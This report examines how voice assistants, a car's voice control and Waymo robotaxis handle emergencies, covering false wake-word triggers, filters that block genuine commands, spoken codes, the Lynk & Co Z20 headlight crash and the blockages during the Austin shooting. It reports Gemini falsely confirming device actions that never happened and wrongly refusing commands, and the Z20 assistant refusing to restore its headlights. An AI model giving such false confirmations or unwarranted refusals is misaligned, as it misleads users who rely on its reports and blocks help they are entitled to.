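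The later steps have become faster. Google (2026) reported in its release notes that in April it cut up to 1.5 seconds from the time Gemini takes to control lights and plugs. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported in November that speed improvements for common commands had reached all users. A delay of a second or two is small compared with the nearly three minutes a pan takes to ignite, but it can grow if a frightened person gets no response, starts again and talks over the assistant's reply.

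### Commands that nobody gave

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake. They played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and detected activations by filming the speakers' lights, recording their network traffic and checking the makers' logs. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations per hour. Most were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to take in a whole sentence.

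Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 13 samples of 24 hours each, including television series, news, people reading aloud and recorded dinner parties. They played every sample twice, then replayed each suspected trigger ten times and checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related one. These are the results for the English wake words:

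| Wake word | False triggers in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per trigger | Example of what set it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1.6 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | "a lesson" |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | A ringing phone |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 | "Eddard" |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 14 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 35 | "a city" |

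The two studies seem to disagree about how consistently the same sound activates a speaker. Dubois and colleagues found that most false activations did not recur in a second round. In the other study, about three-quarters of the triggers for Amazon's and Google's speakers worked in at least four of ten replays, but that figure excludes sounds that never worked again, which raises it. A household probably cannot learn to avoid all the phrases that activate its speaker, because many of them do so only occasionally.

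Six hours of environmental noise without speech or music did not trigger any of the speakers. A siren or a breaking window is therefore unlikely to wake an assistant on its own, though a car horn in an episode of *The Simpsons* did set off "Alexa". People shouting to each other during an emergency are more likely to wake one.

The check on the company's servers caught only about half of the false triggers for some wake words. Microsoft's let through just 8 of 197. Amazon also kept acoustic fingerprints of its own advertisements so that they would not activate Echo speakers. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, many speakers send identical audio at once, and Amazon can tell them all to stop. This filter would not block thousands of people calling for help after an earthquake, since each would sound different.

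A false activation causes a misfire only if the assistant also finds a command in whatever it hears next. The chance that it finds an emergency command is tiny, but there are a great many smart speakers. At 0.95 activations per hour, a home with the television on for four hours a day would have almost 1,400 a year. If only one activation in a million led to an unwanted call for help, a million such homes would produce about 1,400 false calls a year. Those calls are tolerable if a person answers and asks what is wrong, but less so if software sends the police directly.

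Smart speakers are no longer new, and their makers have kept working to reduce mishearing. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that Google had made Gemini better at filtering out accidental wake words. But any such filter can also reject a real call for help.

### Genuine commands that get blocked

When people shout over noise or in fear, their pitch rises, their vowels lengthen and their consonants become harder to pick out, so recognition software trained mostly on calm speech is likely to make more errors. Someone who has breathed in smoke may be hoarse, and someone having a stroke may slur their words. Accents and speech impairments can cause errors even on an ordinary day, and an emergency adds to them.

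A smoke alarm makes speech harder to hear and leaves little time to speak between beeps. American smoke alarms generally sound three half-second beeps and then pause for a second and a half. "Alexa" fits into the pause, but "Alexa, call for help" barely does, even with perfect timing.

Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, show how much a filter can hinder genuine users. The Samsung researchers used 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, which human annotators had labelled as intentional (2,358) or accidental (1,309). A language model received a description of the sound, the transcript and the situation, and estimated whether the user had meant to activate the assistant. The assistant blocked an activation only if the model's confidence that it was accidental reached a threshold.

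The researchers then added a layer that learns from what users do next. If someone says "stop" or "I didn't ask you", the layer infers that the activation was accidental. If they repeat the command, it infers that the assistant wrongly blocked them. It stores a general description of the conditions and gives it to the model in later interactions.

| Confidence needed to block | System | Genuine commands blocked, clean audio | Genuine commands blocked, flawed audio | Accidental activations blocked |
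| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | Model alone | 6% | 21% | 55% |
| 0.85 | With added layer | 2% | 7% | 43% |
| 0.90 | Model alone | 3% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.90 | With added layer | 2% | 7% | 41% |
| 0.95 | Model alone | 0% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.95 | With added layer | 0% | 3% | 18% |

The flawed audio had problems such as background noise, other voices, unclear pronunciation or missing words. At the middle threshold, the model alone blocked 11% of genuine commands in flawed audio and 3% in clean audio, though the clean sample had only 100 commands, of which three were blocked. None of the labels covered shouting or sirens, and the model could block more than 11% of commands from frightened people beside a smoke alarm.

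The added layer reduced both kinds of error at 0.90, but some of the flawed recordings were also used to build its memory. In a fairer test, the layer corrected 54% of 180 confident mistakes by the original model, all from sessions it had not learned from. The same users could still appear in both sets of sessions, so its performance for a new household is unknown. The improvement may also have been uneven across accents, and the dataset doesn't record users' demographics to help check this.

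The layer typically adds less than 60 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle, but what it learns could be a problem in an emergency. Saraswat and colleagues treat silence after an unexpected response as a possible sign that nobody wanted the assistant, though they acknowledge that silence is ambiguous. A phone that has detected a crash does the opposite and calls for help if nobody responds. The layer also discards rare anomalies to keep its memory small, and real emergencies are rare in any household. If loud, fast speech in a home nearly always comes from films, a smart speaker might learn to ignore a resident who sounds the same.

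The system blocks activations silently. That is pleasant when the television caused the activation, but a person calling for help needs to know that the assistant has rejected the call. If each attempt had an 11% chance of failing, two attempts would both fail more often than the roughly 1% expected from independent failures, because the siren that spoiled the first attempt is still sounding during the second. A spoken "I didn't catch that" or a red light would at least let the person know to come closer or pick up a phone. Exempting emergency phrases from blocking would also help, though television dramas would set off some extra calls.

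### Recognising a voice

Speaker verification authenticates a person by voice. The user first records some speech, and the software computes a set of numbers that describe the voice. It then scores how closely the voice in each later command matches this profile. If the score reaches a threshold, the software accepts the speaker as that user.

A speaker recognition system can accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) or reject the right one (a false rejection). Raising the threshold for a match makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common. Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the two are equal. That figure is a poor guide to emergencies if it was measured on calm speech in quiet rooms.

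An invented example shows why. Suppose that the owner's scores average 0.70 when calm and 0.55 when shouting over a siren. Strangers average 0.30, and a good synthetic copy of the owner's voice averages 0.65. In every case the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then:

| Threshold | Calm owner rejected | Shouting owner rejected | Stranger accepted | Synthetic copy accepted |
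| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.02% | 2% | 31% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 31% | 2% | 93% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 84% | 0.02% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the equal error rate is about 2%, but the system rejects the owner nearly a third of the time when she shouts. Lowering the threshold enough to accept her lets in about as many strangers. No threshold separates her shouting from the copy of her voice, because the copy sounds more like her calm voice than her shouting does.

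Real systems have different numbers. Engineers can reduce the problem by training the systems on emotional and noisy speech or by adding software to detect signs of playback or synthesis. Short commands, such as the one-syllable "stop" that people tend to say when they want an alarm to end, make the problem worse because they contain less of the voice to compare.

Smart speaker makers have mostly used voice recognition to personalise answers. Schönherr and colleagues explain that a voice profile did not affect whether the speaker activated, since guests are supposed to be able to use the device. They add that the feature was not meant for security because a similar voice or a recording can fool it. For actions that could let a burglar in, the companies ask for a code instead.

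### What the assistants can do in an emergency

| Request | Alexa | Google's speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for help | By voice, through a paid service with human agents | From the phone app |
| React to the sound of a smoke alarm | If switched on, alerts phones, warns people at home and can offer to call | With a subscription, alerts phones |
| Disarm a burglar alarm | Off by default; needs a spoken code each time | Google recommends a PIN |
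| Unlock a door | Off by default; needs a spoken PIN each time | Google recommends a PIN |

Alexa's emergency helpline costs $5.99 a month and is available only in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *Can Amazon Alexa call 911?* The user says "Alexa, call for help" and reaches an agent, who can send police, firefighters or an ambulance. GearBrain, a technology site, explains that Alexa cannot dial 911 itself and that the agents verify the situation before arranging a response. Users can practise by saying "Alexa, test emergency helpline". Amazon recommends doing this monthly, which is good advice because it lets people learn the phrase while they are calm.

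When an Echo detects a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, it can ask whether to call an agent, according to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Emergency Assist Smart Alerts On or Off*. A copy of Amazon's guide on Manuals.plus adds that Alexa announces the alarm on every Echo in the home and tells people to leave. The user can easily escalate or de-escalate the response by answering the question, but the Echo only offers to call, whereas a phone that detects a crash can call on its own. A resident overcome by smoke must therefore rely on someone who receives the phone alert to call for help.

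Those alerts can be wrong. A reviewer for Reviewed had an Echo in a bathroom that reported breaking glass several times when the sound came from a television in the bedroom. The mistake is easy to correct because the alert goes to a phone with a recording attached, but it would matter much more if the sound alone summoned a patrol.

Customers with Google's speakers still have to make emergency calls through the phone app, which can surprise them. Carollocc (2023), a user of Google's support forum, set up and verified emergency calling, then found that a Nest Mini speaker could not call 911.

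### Codes spoken aloud

Amazon's developer documentation, last updated in September 2026, sets out the rules for disarming a burglar alarm through Alexa. The owner must switch the feature on, and Alexa asks for a code whenever somebody uses it. The owner can create a new voice code, which Alexa checks, or use the alarm's existing four-digit PIN, which the alarm company checks. The choice matters if somebody is forced to disarm the alarm. If Alexa checks the code, it tells the panel to disarm but does not pass on the code, so the panel cannot recognise a duress code. The alarm company could recognise one if it checks the PIN.

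The panel can report burglary, fire, carbon monoxide and water alarms to Alexa, and Alexa can arm or disarm the panel or check its status. The interface has no instruction for "this is a fire, not a burglar" or "the smoke is from the toaster". The language model may well understand a user who says either, but it cannot pass the correction to the panel. Better speech recognition cannot fix this; alarm makers and assistant makers would have to agree on a message for changing the type of an emergency.

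Door locks follow similar rules. According to an older Consumer Reports article, unlocking through Alexa was off by default and required a spoken PIN, and three wrong attempts disabled voice unlocking. The limit stops a burglar from guessing the PIN, but it can block a resident who cannot remember the number or whose digits the speaker cannot make out over a siren. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* calls for a PIN managed by the carmaker to have at least four digits, with a reminder to reset it every 60 days. Frequent changes limit the damage from a stolen code, but they give people less time to learn each new number.

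Saying a code aloud reveals it to everyone in the room. A burglar already inside can hear the owner disarm the alarm, and a guest can overhear the code and use it on a later visit. Entering the code on a keypad or phone would keep it private.

Google's *Secondary User Verification* distinguishes a PIN from a simple yes or no, and advises developers not to rely on a yes or no for security devices. Asking "Do you want to unlock the front door?" is a good way to check that the assistant understood the command, but it can't establish who gave it, because an intruder can also say yes. In an emergency, when noise is the main difficulty, a smart speaker often needs to check that it understood the command, and a yes-or-no question takes less time than a PIN.

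### When the assistant reports something that did not happen

A voice assistant can accept a command and still fail to carry it out. *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) describes reports from smartwatch users that Gemini confirmed it had controlled lights, air conditioners and other devices when nothing had happened. Google said it had fixed this, but some drivers then found that Gemini rejected smart home commands from the car that had worked before.

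The refusal is annoying, but the user knows to try something else. A false confirmation is more dangerous, because someone who asks for the gas heater to be turned off and hears "OK" will move on to the next problem. Google's release notes for May also mention fewer cases of Gemini wrongly saying it can't do something.

An ordinary fault can become serious when a household relies on the feature in an emergency. *Google Is Fixing a Gemini Bug That Breaks Home Broadcasts* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a bug in the command that plays a spoken message on every speaker in the home. Gemini sometimes replied to the person instead of sending the message. If this happened when someone downstairs tried to warn of a kitchen fire, the people upstairs would not hear the message, and the person downstairs might think they had been warned.

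Assistants can also pick up their own speech. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*, reported that Gemini's conversational mode sometimes treated its own voice as the user's, interrupted itself and created duplicate timers after hearing its own confirmation. Google was rolling out improvements. An assistant that announces an alarm and then listens for an answer must be especially good at ignoring its own voice, or it could mistake its warning for a reply.

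Errors in reading camera images have more consequences than they used to. Since May 2026, Google's customers have been able to describe an event in plain words, such as a person taking out the rubbish, and have other devices react when a camera detects it. Google advises them to describe only things the camera can clearly see. Owners can also tell the system about their pets, which Google says reduces misidentifications. Reporting "a dog is in the kitchen" about the wrong dog does no harm by itself. But if the owner has set the lights or the heating to respond to such reports, an error can set them off wrongly, and the owner then has to undo that as well as correct the description.

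The best remedy for false confirmations is for the assistant to report what the device has done rather than the command it sent. Amazon's interface for burglar alarms supports this. After disarming, the panel returns its current state and any alarms that are still active, so Alexa could tell the user that the system is off but the fire alarm is not. This works only if the device measures its own state correctly. Even then, a smart plug can confirm that it has cut the power, but not that the pan has stopped burning.

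### Children, guests and carers

Most households include people who have never recorded a voice profile. Some of them know the most about an emergency, such as a child who finds a parent unconscious or a carer who knows what a resident's breathing normally sounds like. Alexa's emergency service works on children's Echo speakers, according to Amazon, and asking for help requires no code. A child who needs help shouldn't have to pass a voice test. Easy access will lead to some prank calls, but an agent can usually find out what is going on by talking to the child.

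Google's assistant also lets everyone in the home use basic functions, but the household's managers control access to recorded video. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, they can restrict voice searches of camera history to people with a voice profile, or open them to guests and children. The restriction protects privacy, but it also prevents a babysitter who hears glass break from asking the assistant what the back-door camera recorded. The household could give her temporary access, though someone would have to think of it before going out and remember to remove it later.

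A guest who wants to disarm the alarm or unlock a door needs the code. This is reasonable for a burglar alarm but less so for a door that people need to get through during a fire. They should be able to open it by hand from the inside, regardless of how the assistant responds. For carers, a personal code that works only during their shifts would be safer than the family's code, which a former employee could still know. The weakness is again administrative, because agencies send replacements at short notice and a replacement is the least likely to have a working code.

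### The authorised user who wants the call stopped

All these checks depend on the danger coming from outside the household. An abusive partner may own the account, have a voice profile and know every code, so authentication can work as designed and still give the attacker control.

Calling by voice is risky in this situation because the attacker can hear both the request and the agent's reply through the speaker. Notifications create another risk. Up to 25 emergency contacts, who are meant to be friends and relatives, receive messages when a call begins and when it ends, according to *Alexa Emergency Assist Information*, a help page from Ring, Amazon's home security company. If the partner is one of these contacts and is out of the house, he learns from the message that she has called for help.

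The guide on Manuals.plus also describes a primary emergency contact, whom the service may ring for approval to send the emergency services. For an older person living alone, a daughter with a key could prevent a needless ambulance. But many people would choose their spouse, and if the spouse is the attacker, the service could ask him whether to send the police. An agent who has heard a person ask for help should not need anyone else's approval, and should avoid ringing a contact who might be in the same home.

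When one person turns off emergency calling in the Google Home app, Google turns it off for everyone who shares the subscription. The others can still dial 911 as usual, but they may not discover the change until they look for the button in an emergency. Google could let each adult control the feature on their own phone. Or it could notify the others when somebody switches it off, though a notice would be less useful to someone whose partner reads her messages.

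A command to scale back the emergency response is harder to handle during the call. Suppose someone says "Alexa, call for help", and a man then shouts "Alexa, stop". He may be attacking the caller, or he may be a father stopping his teenager's prank. His voice profile proves only that he lives there. The word "stop" is also ambiguous, because Gemini takes it as an instruction to end a reply or a conversation, but a woman may be shouting it at her attacker, not at the device.

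The smart speaker could check whether the person stopping the call is the person who started it. This form of speaker verification compares two recent samples from the same noisy room instead of matching a shout to a calm recording. But it would still make mistakes with a word as short as "stop", and it would prevent the father from stopping the joke call. It would also fail if the attacker forced the woman to withdraw the call herself.

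The comparison would be more useful as information for the agent. The burglar alarm industry's grading standard already treats a cancellation with an unauthorised code as a reason for greater concern. Similarly, the smart speaker could keep the line open and show the agent that a second voice had asked to end the call. The agent could then ask to speak to the first person, listen to what is happening, and send the police if the answers do not fit. The father would have to spend a minute explaining.

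This leaves the decision with an agent who can be fooled. A calm partner who says his wife has been drinking may sound more believable than she does, and agents would need training to expect this. An open line also means a household cannot immediately switch off a microphone that somebody activated by accident, which many people would dislike. A fair compromise would be to let anyone end a call if no agent has answered and the recording contains no clear request for help. Once somebody has asked for help, the agent should decide whether to end the call.

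People who cannot speak safely can avoid the announcement by sending a text message or pressing a discreet button on a phone. A spoken duress code, a prearranged phrase that sounds like an ordinary request, would work even if a woman's partner had taken her phone. But she would have to choose words that neither the family nor the television ever uses, set up the phrase without his knowledge on an account he may control, and remember it under attack.

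## A car that switched off its headlights: a command misunderstood and a reversal refused

On 25 February 2026, a spoken request to turn off the reading lights in a Lynk & Co Z20 also switched off its headlights on an unlit motorway in China. Spoken requests to turn them back on failed, and the car hit the guardrail. No one was injured. The driver had only seconds to correct the mistake, whereas someone at home can usually repeat a command that a smart speaker has misunderstood.

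The Z20 is a compact electric SUV made by Lynk & Co, which belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely. The main facts are not in doubt, since dashcam video shows the crash and a company executive confirmed the incident (Ismail, 2026, *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*).

Reports disagree about when the crash happened and who gave the command. On 26 February, Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car news service, placed the crash in the early hours of the 25th, but on 8 March it placed the crash in the evening. Landes, in *Voice Command Turns Car Into Death Trap on Chinese Highway*, gives the time as 1 a.m. Most reports attribute the command to the driver, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger.

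Reports also differ on how the car responded to the request to turn the headlights back on. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* gives the reply as "operation could not be completed", while Landes reports that the assistant said the function was temporarily unavailable. Those could be two translations of the same sentence. But Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that the assistant did not respond to several attempts to wake it, which would be a different fault.

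### Two faults

The first fault was a misunderstood command. According to Internet Info Agency on 1 March, the assistant took "turn off all reading lights" to mean "turn off all vehicle lights". If so, it got only one word wrong, "reading", which limited the command to the cabin. Speech recognition will keep making such mistakes, so a car has to be safe when they happen.

The second fault was that a voice command could switch the Z20's headlights off but not on again. The first fault might not have caused a crash if the lights had come back at once. Switching headlights on by mistake does almost no harm, but switching them off by mistake at night can kill people, so a sensible system would accept "on" from anybody and check "off" carefully.

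Lynk & Co does not appear to have explained why, so the mechanism has to be inferred. The headlight switch in an older car closed a circuit, but Gasgoo explains that in newer cars a central computer controls the headlights, windows and air conditioning, and the voice assistant can in principle adjust any of them. Some manufacturers add what Gasgoo calls a "safety gate", which checks the car's speed and whether it is night before allowing a command. Internet Info Agency reported on 1 March that the Z20's software did not adequately separate the permissions for safety-critical functions.

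Tests by owners of other electric cars point to a more specific possibility. Ismail reports that these cars mostly blocked specific commands to switch off the headlights, but that on some models vague commands about "all" lights worked. Suppose that, to protect the headlights, the Z20's developers had written a rule against controlling them by voice while driving, and had attached it to commands that name them. "Turn off all lights" would bypass the rule, because it is a separate command that goes to every lamp at once, but the rule would then block "Turn on the headlights" and keep them off.

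This would explain the reply that the operation could not be completed, but it remains a guess. The software may instead have stalled. Owners told Gasgoo that they had known of the fault for some time and that restoring the lights to normal ultimately took a reboot. A small software change would fix the rule if that was at fault, but if the software stalled, the driver needed a control that did not depend on it.

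### The apology and the update

Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on Weibo on 26 February. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), he said the company had already sent out a software update that allows the headlights of a moving car to be switched off only by hand. The update covers every Z20 and installs itself once the car is online, so, as with the Nest smoke alarm, a car that never connects keeps the fault.

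The update deals with the dangerous command, but Mu Jun's reported statement does not mention the car's failure to turn the headlights back on. It is therefore unclear whether a driver who accidentally switches them off by hand could turn them back on by voice.

Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) reported that some owners were reassured by the speed of the response, while others said the flaw "should never have occurred". Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told the newspaper that the incident was a stage in the development of smart cars, not a failure of product quality. He also expected voice recognition to need another five to ten years, or longer, to mature, which is a good reason not to let it control headlights until then.

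Internet Info Agency reported on 8 March that some observers wanted a formal recall. The remote update almost certainly reached drivers faster than workshop visits would have, but a recall would have put the defect on the public record. Geely did recall 74,037 Lynk & Co cars in August 2026, but AutoTechInsight's *Zhejiang Geely recalls over 74,000 Lynk & Co vehicles* attributes that recall to a possible defect in the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

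### What owners of other cars found

Within a day of the crash, drivers were filming themselves asking their own cars to switch off the headlights. Internet Info Agency summarised the results on 27 February:

- Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 switched off their headlights when the driver said "turn off all lights".
- Teslas told the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's cars required the gear selector to be in Park.
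- XPeng's cars accepted the command only through a shortcut that the owner had set up.

Customer service at Zeekr, another Geely brand, said that its cars did not normally support the command while driving, but the tests contradicted this. Zeekr has since changed how its software handles vague commands and begun a review of its safety functions. Deepal's customer service said that "actual operation takes precedence", which does not tell drivers what the car will do.

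Gasgoo adds that other Lynk & Co models rejected the command while in Drive, so the company already had a safeguard that the Z20 lacked.

These were informal tests of individual cars, and another software version might behave differently. The reported results also cover only switching the lights off. A car that passes this test could still leave its driver without headlights if some other fault turned them off and the car then rejected a request to switch them back on.

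### Eighty-three metres

If a spoken exchange takes three seconds from the wake word to the action, a car at 100 km/h travels about 83 metres in that time. If the first attempt fails and the driver tries again, the car travels about 167 metres in total.

A button is faster. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions* (2026) cites simulated tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, in which drivers took an average of 1.2 seconds to switch on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. These figures are a rough guide, because the article does not identify the tests and hazard lights are not headlights. The three seconds for speech is an assumption.

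How much these distances matter depends on the road. If the road bends and the driver, unable to see it, carries straight on, the car drifts out of its lane by approximately:

sideways drift = (distance travelled)² / (2 × radius of the bend)

For a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, this gives:

| Way of restoring the lights | Time | Distance at 100 km/h | Sideways drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
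| Button | 1.2 seconds | 33 m | 0.6 m |
| One spoken exchange | 3 seconds | 83 m | 3.5 m |
| Touchscreen | 4.7 seconds | 131 m | 8.5 m |
| Two spoken exchanges | 6 seconds | 167 m | 13.9 m |

The Z20 is 1.85 metres wide, so in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane it has about 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A driver who presses a button is still in the lane when the lights come back. Even a successful spoken exchange takes longer, and because drift grows with the square of the time, the car is nearly a full lane off course by the end of it.

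The calculation leaves out the time the driver needs to realise what has happened, which would make every row worse. It also leaves out braking and steering from memory, which would help. But braking hard on a dark road is itself dangerous if the rear lights are off too, as they probably were in the Z20.

Z20 owners told Gasgoo that they worked around the problem by pulling the high-beam lever and holding it. This is quick for a driver who knows about it, but it occupies a hand for as long as the road is dark. Stalks on some other cars also control only some of the lighting functions. Volvo Cars' *Operating the driving lights* describes one that flashes the high beam after a short pull and springs back, while the driver selects the automatic lighting mode on the display.

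A driver who normally controls the lights by voice will probably speak to the car again before thinking of the lever. Lei Wen, a lawyer, told Gasgoo that the carmaker's liability could depend on whether it had adequately explained the physical controls to owners. Even a clear explanation in the manual is little help to a driver who read it a year ago.

### Keeping the lights on and getting them back

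Lynk & Co chose the simplest remedy, barring the command while the car is moving. The bar has to apply to the command's result rather than its wording, because a list of forbidden sentences will always miss some way of saying "all the lights". A check at the headlights themselves can block any spoken command that would turn them off while the car is moving, and the software can still carry out the harmless part of the command. With such a check, the Z20 would have turned off its reading lights and kept its headlights on.

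A carmaker could instead require confirmation for dangerous changes. Had the Z20's assistant asked "Turn off the headlights?", the driver would have discovered the misunderstanding while the road was still lit. "Are you sure?" is a poor safeguard under stress, but this driver was not yet stressed, and a question that names the headlights is easy to answer. The three-second delay would also have done no harm. Asking for confirmation before switching the headlights on would cause the same delay when it is most harmful.

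Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) applies a similar principle to gear selectors. Its design guidance, *車両の操作系装置の設計上の配慮事項等について* (2023), recommends requiring drivers to combine several actions to leave Park or enter Reverse.

Neither remedy helps once the lights are out, so the car needs an undo function that restores the previous state. Undo should be a safety function in its own right because it is much simpler for the software than a new command. The assistant only has to restore a setting it recorded a few seconds earlier, whereas "turn on the headlights" requires it to work out which lights the driver means and whether the rules allow the change. Undo also spares the driver from diagnosing the problem, which helps when they cannot tell whether a command, a fuse or the whole electrical system has failed.

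Any type of command that can make a change should be able to reverse it without a further permission check. If a voice command can switch the headlights off, one must also be able to switch them back on. Authentication would serve no purpose here, since a passenger's request for light is as safe as the driver's.

An undo command also needs limits. For headlights, it should only switch them back on, because an accidental "undo" must not switch off headlights the driver has just turned on. The safe direction is less obvious for other functions. For example, a car that has unlocked its doors after a crash should not lock them again because somebody said "put it back".

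Many computers restore the old display settings unless the user confirms the new ones within a few seconds. This works well for a display, but a car moving at 100 km/h would travel 139 metres without headlights before even a five-second timer restored them.

A spoken undo is useless if the assistant has stopped responding, so the driver also needs a physical control that overrides the software. A button that only sends a request to the same central computer may not work when that computer stalls. A knob with its own connection to the headlights can keep them on, whatever the spoken command or software fault, as long as it points to "on". The extra parts and wiring cost money, which is one reason carmakers like screens. The knob could still fail, but it would be unlikely to fail at the same moment as the voice assistant.

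### China's draft rules on buttons

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published draft rules on physical controls on 12 February, according to SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026). The crash 13 days later gave the proposal publicity and an example. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported that industry experts were calling for a return to physical backups for safety-related controls.

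The draft revises a standard on symbols for controls and warning lights. IGARR's *China* (2026) notes that it adds requirements for physical controls. According to Carz's *China plans to mandate physical controls in cars bans yoke steering wheel* (2026), the controls must have a fixed position, work by touch alone and give feedback that the driver can feel or hear. Basic functions must remain available if the vehicle's system crashes or loses power.

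It is less clear whether the draft covers headlights. Carz lists turn signals, hazard lights and the horn under lighting, along with wipers, gear selection and emergency call systems. GoAuto's *China to mandate physical buttons* (2026) refers to lighting "including" indicators and hazard lights, which could also cover headlights. It is also unclear whether Euro NCAP's requirement for a five-star rating from 2026 covers them in European cars. Chan's *Euro NCAP to require selected physical controls for five-star rating from 2026* (2024) names turn signals, wipers and the horn.

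In August 2026 the Chinese standard was still a draft, by then reported to cover 19 functions. Press reports give July 2027 as the starting date, but SESEC's summary implies a later date for the clauses on physical controls. The standard would take effect on 1 January 2027, and those clauses would apply to new models from around January 2028. Models already approved would have until about July 2028 to comply.

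Even requirements that included headlights might not have prevented the crash. The requirement that controls survive a system crash covers stalled software, but the Z20's software was running when it carried out the wrong command. The reported requirements include no rule about which input takes priority, so a carmaker could install all 19 physical controls and still let a spoken command override what the driver had set by hand.

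### Drivers who cannot reach the switch

Some drivers depend on voice commands, which is the obvious objection to barring them. A driver with limited arm movement may be able to steer with adapted controls but not reach a small knob beside the wheel.

This is a good argument against barring voice control of the headlights altogether. It is a much weaker argument against barring voice commands that would leave a moving car without headlights, because hardly anyone needs to do that at night. Drivers need to switch off the high beam when another car approaches, and a voice command can do that safely because the low beam stays on. Any spoken request for more light should work at any speed.

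Drivers who need adapted controls should also have a physical override within reach, such as a headrest switch, with the same priority over the software as the standard knob.

Voice control is not always hands-free. Tesla's *Voice Commands* instructs drivers to begin by pressing a microphone button, which a driver with limited reach may also find difficult. A wake word would remove that obstacle but cause some accidental activations, which would do little harm if they could only switch the headlights on.

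## Robotaxis at emergency scenes: whose instructions count

The driver of the Z20 could pull a lever, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so when it misreads an emergency the correction usually has to come from outside. It may come from a police officer in the road or from remote assistance, the off-site staff who respond to a driverless car's queries or direct it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with instructions from both people at the scene and remote workers in Austin, Texas, in early 2026. On 1 March, several of its cars reportedly did not respond to police and firefighters who were waving them away from a mass shooting. Seven weeks earlier, another of its cars had correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

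### Two blockages in one night

A gunman killed three people and wounded 15 others on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m., according to the Austin Chronicle's report on an April council hearing. About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to a passenger stopped in the middle of nearby Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. The company said the car was trying to make a U-turn because the road ahead was closed.

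Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of what followed. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. About 30 seconds later, he was able to get into the front seat. He then needed nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the driving software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

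The officer followed the procedure and it worked, but it took longer than the paramedics were willing to wait. They had already turned the ambulance round to find another route.

The other blockage was at Sixth and Guadalupe, where the fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the hearing that four or five Waymos were queued at the junction with ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars south, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance.

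A red light can't explain this, since the light must also have turned green. The cars may have been giving way to the emergency vehicles around them, as Waymo designs them to do. If so, the hand signals were redirecting commands, which meant that the cars should help by driving on instead of giving way.

Waymo sent nobody to the hearing. It told the Chronicle that it had given officials a confidential account of the event, including the improvements it planned.

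Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, played down the harm, saying he did not believe there had been "any impact on patient outcomes", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. City officials told the hearing much the same about the car on Nueces Street. The Chronicle reports no such assurance about the junction, where several ambulances were waiting. Council member Paige Ellis objected to police and medics having to spend any time on the cars during an attack.

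Waymo points out that its cars have driven more than six million miles in Austin with 80% fewer injury crashes than other drivers. That record strongly supports having them on the road, but it shows little about how they handle emergency scenes, because those make up a tiny share of the miles.

The city had also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) away. An ambulance commander said the company's exclusion zone was much smaller, and Ellis said it appeared about half an hour after dispatchers asked for it. Waymo says it set up initial zones as soon as it heard from the city and enlarged them as the scale of the emergency became clear. Both accounts could be true if the early zones were too small for anyone on the ground to notice.

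### How a responder can redirect the car

Police and firefighters have several ways to correct a Waymo, and the slower ones generally involve more checking:

| Method | Time | How the car or company knows the responder is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand signals | Seconds if the car responds; several minutes without success at Sixth and Guadalupe | Appearance, and any emergency vehicles nearby |
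| Opening a door | Seconds, if it is unlocked | No check; this only keeps the car still |
| Voice link in the car | Up to 30 seconds to reach staff under California's rules | Staff can question the person and ask for identification |
| Hotline or QR code | Up to 30 seconds for an answer under California's rules | Name and agency, plus more proof if staff ask for it |
| Manual driving | About a minute and a half after scanning the code in Austin | Staff must authorise it |
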